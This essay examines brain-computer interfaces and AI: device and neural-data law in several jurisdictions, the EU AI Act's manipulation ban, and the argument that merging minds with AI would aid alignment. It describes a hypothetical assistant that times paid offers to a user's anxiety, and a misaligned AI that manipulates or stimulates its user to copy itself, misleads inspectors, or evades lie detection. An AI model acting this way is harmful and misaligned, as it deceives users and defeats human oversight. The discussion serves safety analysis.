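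In 2022, the US Congress required companies applying to sell connected medical devices to show "reasonable assurance" that the devices are secure, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance* explains. The FDA issued its latest advice on how to do this on 3 February 2026, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. Companies don't have to follow the advice itself, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes.

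### Watching for drift

A system that passes every test at launch can change later as its maker updates it, it learns from the user, or the implant ages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose monitoring it throughout its life and giving users and regulators access to the results. The monitoring would check whether the decoder increasingly favours interpretations that keep the user engaged over those she intended, and whether a model that started by filling in signals from failed electrodes has begun to invent them.

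How quickly a monitor could detect a change depends on which mistakes it counts. The assistant with 20 actions a day normally makes seven mistakes a week. If its error rate doubles, it will make about 14, which would happen by chance at the normal rate in only about one week in a hundred. But only about 11 mistakes a year normally get past an independent confirmation step. If the monitor counts only those, a doubled error rate would raise the monthly count from about one to two, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The monitor should therefore count errors before the confirmation step removes them.

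Counting the user's rejections is an unreliable way to monitor the decoder, even though each "no" marks a probable mistake. If the decoder drifts towards "yes", it will record fewer rejections just as it makes more mistakes, so its performance will appear to improve. Regular faithfulness tests with known answers avoid this problem, though they take some of the user's time. The guardian needs similar tests, because a fall in the number of actions it blocks could mean either that the assistant has improved or that the guardian is missing actions it should block.

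Switching off the decoder when a monitor raises an alarm may leave the user unable to speak, so the device should keep an earlier, tested version of the decoder ready to take over. If the problem is in the electrodes, an older version may not help, and the user will need another way to communicate, such as an eye tracker or a letter board, set up in advance.

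## What does the law already require?

A company can leave out safeguards such as a fallback mode or a check for hidden payments unless a regulator requires them. At the end of 2026, regulators place many requirements on sellers of brain implants, fewer on companies that collect brain data, and very few on AI systems that talk to their users. No statute in the United States, the European Union, Chile or China appears to expressly require an AI system in a BCI to be honest with the person using it, although several laws on medical devices and consumer protection come close.

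### Device safety in the United States

US law puts a long-term brain implant in the highest-risk class of medical devices. A company needs an exemption from the FDA to test one in people, and can sell it only after the agency finds "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. In May 2021 the FDA published guidance on implants for people with paralysis or an amputation. It recommends testing the electrodes, battery and software, and whether users can manage the device at home. The guidance is not binding, and it came out before companies began pairing implants with chatbots.

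This system is awkward for software that keeps changing, because a company normally has to apply again before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

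A plan could probably cover T15's speech decoder, which tests each update before saving it. A learned stimulation policy would be much harder to cover if its developers cannot say in advance how it will change.

The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. A decoder that restores speech is plainly a medical device, but a general-purpose assistant on the same laptop may not be. If Grok drafts an implant user's messages or orders her shopping, the FDA could have reviewed the implant without reviewing Grok. Neuralink might bring the assistant under review by marketing it as part of the implant's medical function. The agency also has a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, which helps makers of sleep headbands as long as they don't claim to treat a disease.

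### Device safety in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also puts active implants in its highest class and requires an independent body to assess them before sale. It covers some products with no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull with electric currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields. Ultrasound uses sound waves instead, so a non-medical ultrasound device like one Merge Labs might one day sell could fall outside the regulation.

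The AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment, as implants do. The maker must then manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, reach a suitable level of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission had proposed loosening the link between the two laws, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise kept both sets of duties.

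The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. Some consumer headsets may belong in this group, which includes emotion recognition systems. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring a person's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. EEG probably counts as biometric data, so the definition, read literally, could cover a decoder that infers what someone wants to type. A court might read it more narrowly, because the Act's drafters were probably thinking of cameras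 that analyze faces.

### Chile and the Emotiv headset

In 2021, Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and it requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, tested it. He bought an Insight EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and used it with a free account. Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a better licence. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

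An appeal court rejected Girardi's case, but on 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. It held that Emotiv needed his specific consent to use the recordings for research, and that agreeing to use the headset did not give that consent. It ordered the company to delete his data and told Chile's health and customs authorities to examine the device. The decision binds Emotiv in Girardi's case, but Chilean courts, unlike American ones, do not have to follow earlier judgments. The ruling is still the clearest example of a court enforcing a right over brain data against a company.

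### Neural data in the American states

American states that regulate neural data have mostly done so by adding it to existing privacy laws. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four of these laws, which define neural data differently.

| State | In force from | Nervous system activity covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only if a company uses the data, or means to, to identify someone |
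| California | January 2025 | The same | Stricter rules apply only when a company infers something about the person |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Leaves out signals from other nerves |

Whether a law covers a product depends on the law's wording. EEG headphones that score the wearer's focus measure brain activity and infer something from it, so the laws of California and Connecticut should cover them. Colorado's might not, because the headphones don't need to identify anyone. Meta's wristband, which picks up muscle signals, falls outside Connecticut's definition and probably outside Montana's, which excludes "motor activity". California's definition could be read to include or exclude it.

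Montana's limit looks accidental. Its legislators added neural data to a genetic testing law without changing that law's definition of a covered "entity", which Victory thinks may considerably narrow the range of companies it applies to. Connecticut's privacy law, by contrast, has since October 2026 been able to cover businesses that process sensitive data even if they have too few customers to meet the usual thresholds, according to Katten's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* (2026).

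Delaware's governor signed a similar law on 2 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will require companies to get consent before processing neural data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company will be able to sell such data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for and the customer agrees to it after a clear notice. The law also treats some inferences as sensitive data, which matters because an anxiety score can reveal more about a person than the voltages used to calculate it.

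Vermont passed two laws in 2026. The first, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of one's brain activity. It places no duties on companies and defines none of its terms, though an advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027. The original bill had two stronger provisions that did not survive. It would have forbidden devices to bypass people's conscious decisions without their consent, according to BillTrack50's summary, and Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists it among the bills that would have let individuals sue.

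The second Vermont law is an ordinary privacy act. Starting in January 2028, it will require consent to process neural data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) describes another California law, in force from 1 January 2027, that bans employers from using AI surveillance tools that collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. Tools that ensure safety are exempt, so a haulage company could probably still check whether its drivers are drowsy. The fine is at most $500 per violation, which would be a small expense for a large employer unless the state counted each worker or each day as a separate violation.

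Apart from this ban, the state laws put few limits on what an AI does with lawfully obtained data. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate algorithms. A user who accepts the terms of an EEG headset may have agreed to let its assistant learn from her reactions.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. But Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the agency works case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

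Three Democratic senators proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. The bill mainly orders a study. The FTC would have a year to report on the risks of neural data and the gaps in existing law, and the White House science office would issue guidance for federal agencies. The bill would impose no prohibitions on companies. Its opening clauses, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025), state the problem well because they mention the use of neural data to shape behaviour, emotional states and decisions. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025*, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

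A Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken state protections for neural data. It would replace state privacy laws with a single federal standard, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Businesses complain that the current patchwork of laws is expensive to comply with, especially for small companies. They have a point, since four states define neural data in four different ways. But a single standard would help BCI users only if it protected neural data at least as well as the laws it replaced.

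### When does influence become illegal?

The EU has the most direct rule on influence. Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over what a person perceives. The recital helps courts interpret the ban but creates no legal duty of its own.

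For the main ban to apply, four things must be true:

1. The system uses techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

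Suppose the woman with the EEG speller lives in Ireland. Whenever her EEG suggests that she is anxious, her assistant repeats the offer from Hill Street Pharmacy, which pays a commission and charges €5 too much.

She can read the offer, so the message is not subliminal. But she does not know why it appears when it does, and the timing exploits a reaction she can't control, so it may well count as a manipulative technique. It would probably be a weak defence for the company to argue that nobody planned this and the model learned when offers succeed. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission takes the view that a system can qualify as manipulative even if it learned the technique during training. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

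The second and third conditions require evidence about her decisions, which the company's own records may provide. If she accepts 30% of the offers that arrive when she is anxious and 10% of the others, the timing has probably changed some of her choices, though she may be anxious because she is running out of tablets. An experiment that varied the timing at random would settle whether the timing changed her choices, and companies routinely run such experiments.

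For this product, the case probably fails on harm, because she loses only €5 a month, or €60 a year. Recital 29 covers harm that builds up over time, and Article 5 also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could add up the losses of 10,000 users, which come to €600,000 a year. Whether many small losses make one significant harm is an open question.

| What the assistant does | Manipulative technique? | Significant harm? | Banned by Article 5? |
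|---|---|---|---|
| Makes Hill Street's offer once and discloses the commission | No | No | No |
| Repeats the offer when she is anxious | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Uses the same timing to sell her a worthless €6,000 treatment | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Uses it to replace her tablets with a herbal remedy | Probably | Yes, she could have another stroke | Probably |
| Times reminders to take her tablets, as she asked it to | No | No | No |

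A second ban in Article 5 may suit her case better. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. A regulator would have to show that the assistant took advantage of her disability, but not that its technique was hidden or deceptive. For instance, the assistant might have exploited the fact that she needs minutes to type a question that another customer could ask in seconds. But this ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and €5 might still be too little.

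Recital 29 allows ordinary advertising that complies with other laws, and medical treatment given with consent. The ban therefore covers the worst uses of a BCI but permits a good deal of low-level steering, the kind a shopping assistant is most likely to do.

### Laws that come close to requiring honesty

Older consumer law applies more easily to Hill Street. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to hide that someone has paid for a higher place in search results. If the woman asks where to buy her tablets and the assistant puts Hill Street first because of the commission, without telling her, it breaks this rule however little she loses. In the United States, an omission can count as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choice. In 2020 the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a website whose supposedly objective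 rankings of loans depended on what lenders paid.

American law treats a medical device as misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, and the EU's medical device regulation bans misleading claims about safety and performance. A company that advertised a decoder as 97% accurate after testing it only on easy sentences could violate either law. But these rules cover what the company says about its product, and they don't obviously apply when the decoder prints "water" for "walker" without showing that the word was a guess.

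Since August 2026 the AI Act has also required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text or audio must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already on the market. Tools that only assist with editing or don't substantially alter what the user put in are exempt from marking. A faithful speech decoder might qualify for this exemption, but a chatbot that turns three words into a paragraph probably would not. A friend on the phone would not hear the mark, because it is meant for software.

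The high-risk duties that start in 2028 go further by requiring makers to state how accurate a system is and to help the people overseeing it resist automation bias. However, the Act directs this information to "deployers", a term that excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone using a system at home may not receive it even if a hospital does.

Together, these laws would require a company to disclose the commission and advertise its decoder truthfully. None clearly requires the system to tell her which words it guessed or why it spoke when it did. The fiduciary duties that would fill this gap are still only a proposal.

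### Recommendations and guidelines

International bodies have gone further than legislators, mainly because their recommendations are not binding. In its 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked governments and companies to protect personal brain data and watch for misuse. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation warning against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and advising against non-medical use on children.

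UNESCO's text also calls for heightened protection of any data from which someone could infer a mental state, whether or not the data came from the brain. That covers inferences from heart rate or speech, which California's definition leaves out. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) illustrates how slowly such texts take effect. The data protection rules India issued two days after UNESCO's vote contain no category for neural data.

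China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for BCI research in February 2024. They call for informed consent and advise researchers, for now, not to use BCIs to replace or weaken people's decision-making. The guidelines are not legally binding, but China's rules on ethical review are, and they require an extra round of expert review for clinical studies of invasive BCIs. A Chinese research team therefore has a stronger reason to follow the ministry's guidelines than an American company has to follow UNESCO's.

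### Are new rights needed?

Some scholars think existing human rights are too old for this technology. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who helped start the Neurorights Foundation, has campaigned for a similar list that includes free will and fair access to mental enhancement. Supporters of these rights argue that earlier generations had no need to protect thoughts from machines, and that explicit rights let courts act before the technology is widespread.

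The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that most of the proposed new rights are unnecessary. International law already gives absolute protection to freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity. He would rather have courts work out what these rights mean for brain devices than have activists add new ones whose content is unclear. It is hard to say, for example, what a right to free will would forbid. Nita Farahany takes a middle position. She wants cognitive liberty to be recognized, but largely by updating how existing rights are interpreted.

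Victory makes a different objection, that laws about neural data single out the wrong thing. If a company works out someone's emotional state from her breathing and heart rate, she has lost as much privacy as if it had used EEG.

Both sides can cite the Emotiv case. The judges relied on both Chile's new amendment and the older right to privacy, and a decent data protection law could have led to the same order to delete the recordings. Chile's procedure mattered at least as much as the new right, because it lets people bring constitutional claims against private companies, whereas human rights treaties mainly bind governments. New rights can also have drawbacks. Joseph Fins, a doctor and ethicist, has warned that Chile's approach could obstruct research that might help people with severe brain injuries, who often can't give consent themselves.

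A rule that tells her assistant's maker what to do would help the woman with the speller more than a new right alone, like the one in Vermont's first law. Britain's data protection regulator is preparing guidance on neurotechnology and had 20 members of the public discuss it over three sessions in March 2026. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that they wanted specific changes: a new legal category for brain data, stricter standards for devices that send signals to the brain, and restrictions on using brain data for targeted advertising. Twenty people can't speak for a country, but an outright ban on that kind of advertising would cover Hill Street's well-timed offers without anyone having to prove that €5 a month is a significant harm.

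## Would joining human minds to AI make AI safer?

Regulators mostly treat a link between a brain and an AI system as a risk to the user, but Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that it could also protect humanity. They worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, especially in future systems far more capable than any person. They hope that people connected directly to such a system would not be left behind by it.

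### The case for merging

Musk was making this argument before Neuralink became public. According to Muskwiki, an unofficial compilation of his statements, he said in 2016 that people lack bandwidth and should improve the link between the cortex and their digital tools. In 2018 he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was a fast interface "such that we can be symbiotic with AI". By 2024 he was saying that a much higher output rate could "better align collective human will with AI". He put human output at less than one bit a second, and said this would make talking to a person like talking to a tree for a fast AI. He says the idea may help with AI safety, but doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

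In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that if two species both want to dominate the planet, they will fight, so he would rather have "one team" whose members care about one another. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He defines it very loosely, including even becoming close friends with a chatbot, and thinks phones and social media have already started the process. In a 2025 essay that TechRadar quotes, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

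When OpenAI invested in Merge Labs in January 2026, it promised interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" but did not claim that they would make AI safer. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a commentator's essay, argues that people will need to merge with machines to keep their grasp on a world full of advanced AI, which is a more modest case than Musk's.

Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. People cannot direct a powerful AI because they exchange information with it too slowly.
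2. A faster connection would give them more control.
3. A person and an AI joined in this way would share the person's goals.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, however fast the equipment. They count only differences that matter to the task. For an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, the calculation is:

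2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. After "Thank yo", the next letter adds almost no information. How hard the typist hits the key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people mostly take information in, to check whether slow fingers explained the result. In 2023 Tommy Cherry inspected a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Meister said in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight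 bottleneck.

Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though they calculate 13 for spoken English. Much of the gap comes from the method. The higher estimate for speech accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the typist's one bit per character reflects much longer stretches of text. But a disagreement over a factor of four matters little next to the gains of many orders of magnitude that Musk hopes for.

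His own figure of less than one bit a second is an average over a whole day. Someone who typed at 10 bits a second for 2.4 hours and communicated nothing for the rest of the day would average one bit a second. A faster connection wouldn't give that person more to say in the remaining hours.

The table applies the typist's calculation to several implants. It ignores decoding errors, so it flatters them.

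| Method | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| T15's speech implant at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| T12's speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink's preliminary speech result | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Narration at a comfortable pace | 160 words a minute | 13 |

The woman with the EEG speller spells eight correct letters a minute, which is 0.13 bits a second by the same calculation. T15's implant would make her about 35 times faster, but it would halve the typist's speed. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits a second is already near the human range, but it isn't directly comparable with these figures because it comes from selecting targets, which are harder to predict than English.

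Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that we have far more to say than we can express. We could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it seems as if we could think them all at once. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

### What the critics say

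Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would raise the rate enormously. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for telling an AI what to do. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit, although nobody knows why it exists.

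Matt Angle of Paradromics has a commercial interest in fast implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. But this is the body's capacity, and nobody consciously chooses the angle of every joint. Angle accepts that a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959 could carry a person's decisions. His better point is about experience. Telling a robot to play golf is much less fun than playing, and a blind person may want to see her children's faces rather than hear them described. That is a good reason to build better artificial limbs and eyes, but it has little to do with controlling AI.

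The bandwidth premise could still hold if the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings that only an implant could reach. These measurements don't rule that out, because they all come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but doubts that the stream would be orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at its present speed.

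Jiang also distinguishes what a device can record from what a person chooses to express. With more electrodes, a speech implant might detect the word its user chose and also three she considered and rejected. This would increase its measured output, but the rejected words were not her instructions. An AI that acted on them would have more data about her but be less under her control.

### Would more bandwidth mean more control?

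The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote an average of 294 words in under a second. Someone reading at 300 words a minute needs about a minute to read that much. If an implant doubled her reading speed, she would still need about half a minute, far longer than the AI took to write it.

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer niplav, collects arguments on both sides. Its main objection is that merging would mostly let people do faster what they can already do with a keyboard, such as giving feedback, inspecting a model or switching it off. This speedup is a fixed advantage. If an implant makes people twice as fast at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

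Speed helps in some cases. The brain's error response can reveal a mistake before a person could press a button, which could stop a robot arm from spilling hot tea. But it wouldn't help the person spot a flaw in a plan that takes weeks to unfold, because she has to understand the plan before her brain can respond to the flaw.

A fast channel could also give the AI more influence over the person. niplav warns that people have long practice resisting manipulation through speech, but none resisting interference with their neurons. A misaligned AI that could stimulate a user's brain might use her to act outside the computer, for instance to copy itself to a more powerful machine. Nobody can yet write a belief into a brain, but stimulation has already made people feel despair and sincerely hold false beliefs about whether they had moved, so a much better interface might be dangerous.

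The best reply is to let the AI read from the brain but not write to it. niplav accepts that this would prevent direct takeover, but the AI could still learn about human psychology from the recordings and manipulate the user through what she sees on the screen. If she was inspecting the AI's internal workings, it might alter them to mislead her. An AI could also do this to a researcher without an implant, but someone whose reactions it could read would be easier to manipulate.

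Altman's evidence that the merge has begun also counts against the idea that being close to a technology gives people control over it. "Our phones control us," he writes, and he describes getting extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to stop. His plentiful contact with the internet's algorithms didn't give him a way to make them serve his interests.

### Who would do the thinking in a hybrid?

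If the AI half of a merged mind does most of the thinking, the person may have little control over what it does. Richard Price argued in 2017 that the control problem would then reappear inside the hybrid. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had similarly argued in 2005 that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that adding the brain would make almost no difference. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, wrote in 2001 that doing so would let people keep pace with AI for only a few extra decades.

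Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed these arguments in 2015, replied that an artificial extension might preserve a person's values if it were built like the brain and added gradually, but could change them if it were built very differently. Nobody knows how to build a brain-like extension, and today's language models don't resemble the brain in any way that would make them a safe substitute.

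De Garis's argument also overstates the importance of size. A driver can control an engine far stronger than her arms with only a few bits of information a second, because the car responds reliably to the steering wheel. In the shared-control example, where a woman steered a robot arm towards her tea, she lost control of its direction once the AI's share of the decision passed 0.29, because the AI had a different goal. If the AI had shared her goal, its share could have been 0.99 without doing her any harm.

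Merging a human mind with an AI can't create the shared goals that would make the merger safe. niplav argues that an AI that doesn't share the human's goals would have a reason to remove her from the system, since she could interfere with its plans. If the AI already shares her goals, people don't need to merge with it to be safe from it.

Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), which niplav considers the most thorough case for merging, compares AI to a new layer of the brain. The cortex, which handles reasoning, already works with the older limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives. But the two evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, whereas an AI could keep running after its user died. Altman's essay leaves some doubt about whose goals would survive. In The Nation's reading (2026), Altman expects that humanity will not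 exist in its present form for long.

### Bostrom's doubts, and the sword in the arm

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that implants were a good route to greater intelligence. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a device outside the body, which is also easier to upgrade. Like Zheng and Meister, he thought the brain's bottleneck was making sense of data rather than receiving it. To speed up that processing, engineers would have to enhance nearly the whole brain, which he considered equivalent to building a general AI.

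Bostrom was writing about making people superintelligent, which niplav points out is a separate question from whether implants would help align AI. The surgical risks have also started to look more manageable, at least for people with severe paralysis, though the number of patients is still small. Bostrom's argument about understanding has held up better, since none of the faster decoders has made its user think faster.

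Scott Alexander notes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that people have not merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, and he argues that the reason isn't only technical. Surgeons could put a sword in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea. A calculator in the head would be little better than one in the hand. He adds that a real merger with AI might require so much rewiring that it would be unclear whose brain it was.

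He exaggerates how separate people are from their tools. Many deaf people use cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and Rita Leggett said that her seizure-warning device "became me". But these devices replaced or supported something that illness had damaged, so they aren't evidence that many healthy people would accept surgery for a slightly faster connection to a chatbot.

Alexander's other example is chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. niplav expects merged systems to face the same competitive pressure, because a company that removed the slow human would outperform one that kept her.

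Chess is an imperfect comparison because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A person supervising an AI that runs a hospital could tell it which outcomes the patients and staff want, which no program can work out for itself. That is a strong reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't justify connecting their brains to the AI, because they can express most of those wishes in ordinary language.

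### What an interface might still contribute

Some of niplav's arguments for BCIs don't depend on merging. Implants could make safety researchers smarter, or help them see what is happening inside an AI model. But developers racing to build more powerful AI could buy the same implants. Their faster progress might cancel out the safety gains, unless safety researchers got the implants first or the implants improved people's judgement along with their intelligence.

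A person could also provide part of an AI's reward signal. The AI would show her possible outcomes and learn from her brain which she preferred. Here too, the connection is rarely the slow part. If she spends 58 seconds reading two plans and two seconds choosing, an implant that made the choice instant would speed her up by about 3%. Her immediate reaction might also be a worse guide to her values than the answer she gives after thinking. niplav doubts that the brain contains a neat list of ultimate goals that an AI could copy.

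A more radical suggestion is to replace the parts of an AI most likely to become dangerous, such as long-term planning, with people who have BCIs. This would at least give the humans a specific job. But they would be slow, and an AI that handled every short-term step could still influence the plan through what it reported to them.

Better recordings might also advance whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. An emulation could share human values and work faster than a biological researcher, but nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

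After weighing all this, niplav raised their estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5 but still considered other work, such as studying how neural networks work, more promising. They were also troubled that Musk had founded a company on this idea though no one had published a clear account of how it would work.

### Using brain data to improve AI

A separate proposal is to record human or animal brains in the laboratory and use the data to design or train safer AI, without connecting anyone's mind to a machine. Patrick Mineault and colleagues review several ways to do this in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Developers could train a model to represent the world more as a brain does, try to infer what a brain's learning process rewards, or use neuroscience methods to examine artificial networks. The approach appeals because human perception copes well with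 unfamiliar situations that machines still handle poorly.

Some evidence supports the part about perception. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to treat pictures as similar when a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. The classifier became harder to fool with noise and small, deliberately misleading changes. More recently, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva fine-tuned speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the models improved at tasks that depend on meaning.

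These results are useful, but they concern competence. A model that understands speech better isn't necessarily more honest, and it could be better at persuasion. Human brains also produce lies and cruelty, so a developer who trains a model on brain data would need a way to choose which traits it picks up.

The proposal most relevant to honesty is to look for a signal in the brain that tracks whether a person believes a statement. It builds on a method for language models that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a model the same question with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and trained a simple probe on the model's internal activity to assign each version a probability of being true. The probe had no correct answers to learn from. Training minimised this quantity:

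loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. If the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe often identified true answers better than the model's own output did.

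It is hard to know whether such a probe has found what a model believes or just something that goes along with the truth. Researchers could test the method on human volunteers by asking them what they believe, running the same search on their brain scans and comparing the two. They could also ask volunteers to lie and see whether the signal remains. Nobody appears to have published results from such a search.

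In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can find whatever feature stands out most in a language model. When they added irrelevant words to the questions, the probe often learned to detect those words instead of the truth. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that an fMRI lie detector was right about every participant, but its accuracy fell to 33% when they learned to make tiny finger and toe movements. If a person can hide a lie that easily, a capable AI might learn to do so as well.

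### Implants are slower to arrive than AI

Even if joining human minds to AI would make AI safer, the implants would have to be ready in time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* repeats a claim that healthy people could get Neuralink's implants by 2030. But Musk told an audience in 2024 that healthy people would get them only after thousands of patients had used them safely for years (Fortune, 2024).

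Neuralink had just over 30 participants in November 2026. If that number doubled every year, it would reach about 2,000 in late 2032, and the further wait implied by "for years" would put the first implants for healthy people in the mid-2030s. The company could grow faster once it has permission to sell the device, but probably not before late 2029. Merge Labs gives its own timescale as decades.

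AI has been improving much faster than brain-computer interfaces. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps more quickly since 2024. The best cursor speed with a brain-computer interface rose from 3.7 bits a second in a 2017 study to Neuralink's 11.32 in 2026, doubling about every five and a half years. The two cursor tests differed, and task length and bits a second measure very different things, but the gap in pace is large. Cursor speed will also probably level off as it approaches the user's limits.

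In a talk reported by Acts Social, Musk predicted that digital superintelligence would arrive before implants that dramatically augment human abilities. If he is right, people will have to make the first superintelligent systems safe without the help of such implants.

That could change if governments or companies slowed AI development, or if AI sped up implant design. A less invasive device might also reach healthy people sooner. There would still have to be a period when a person merged with an AI did better than the AI alone. In chess, that period lasted about ten years and began when the best programs were barely ahead of the world champion.
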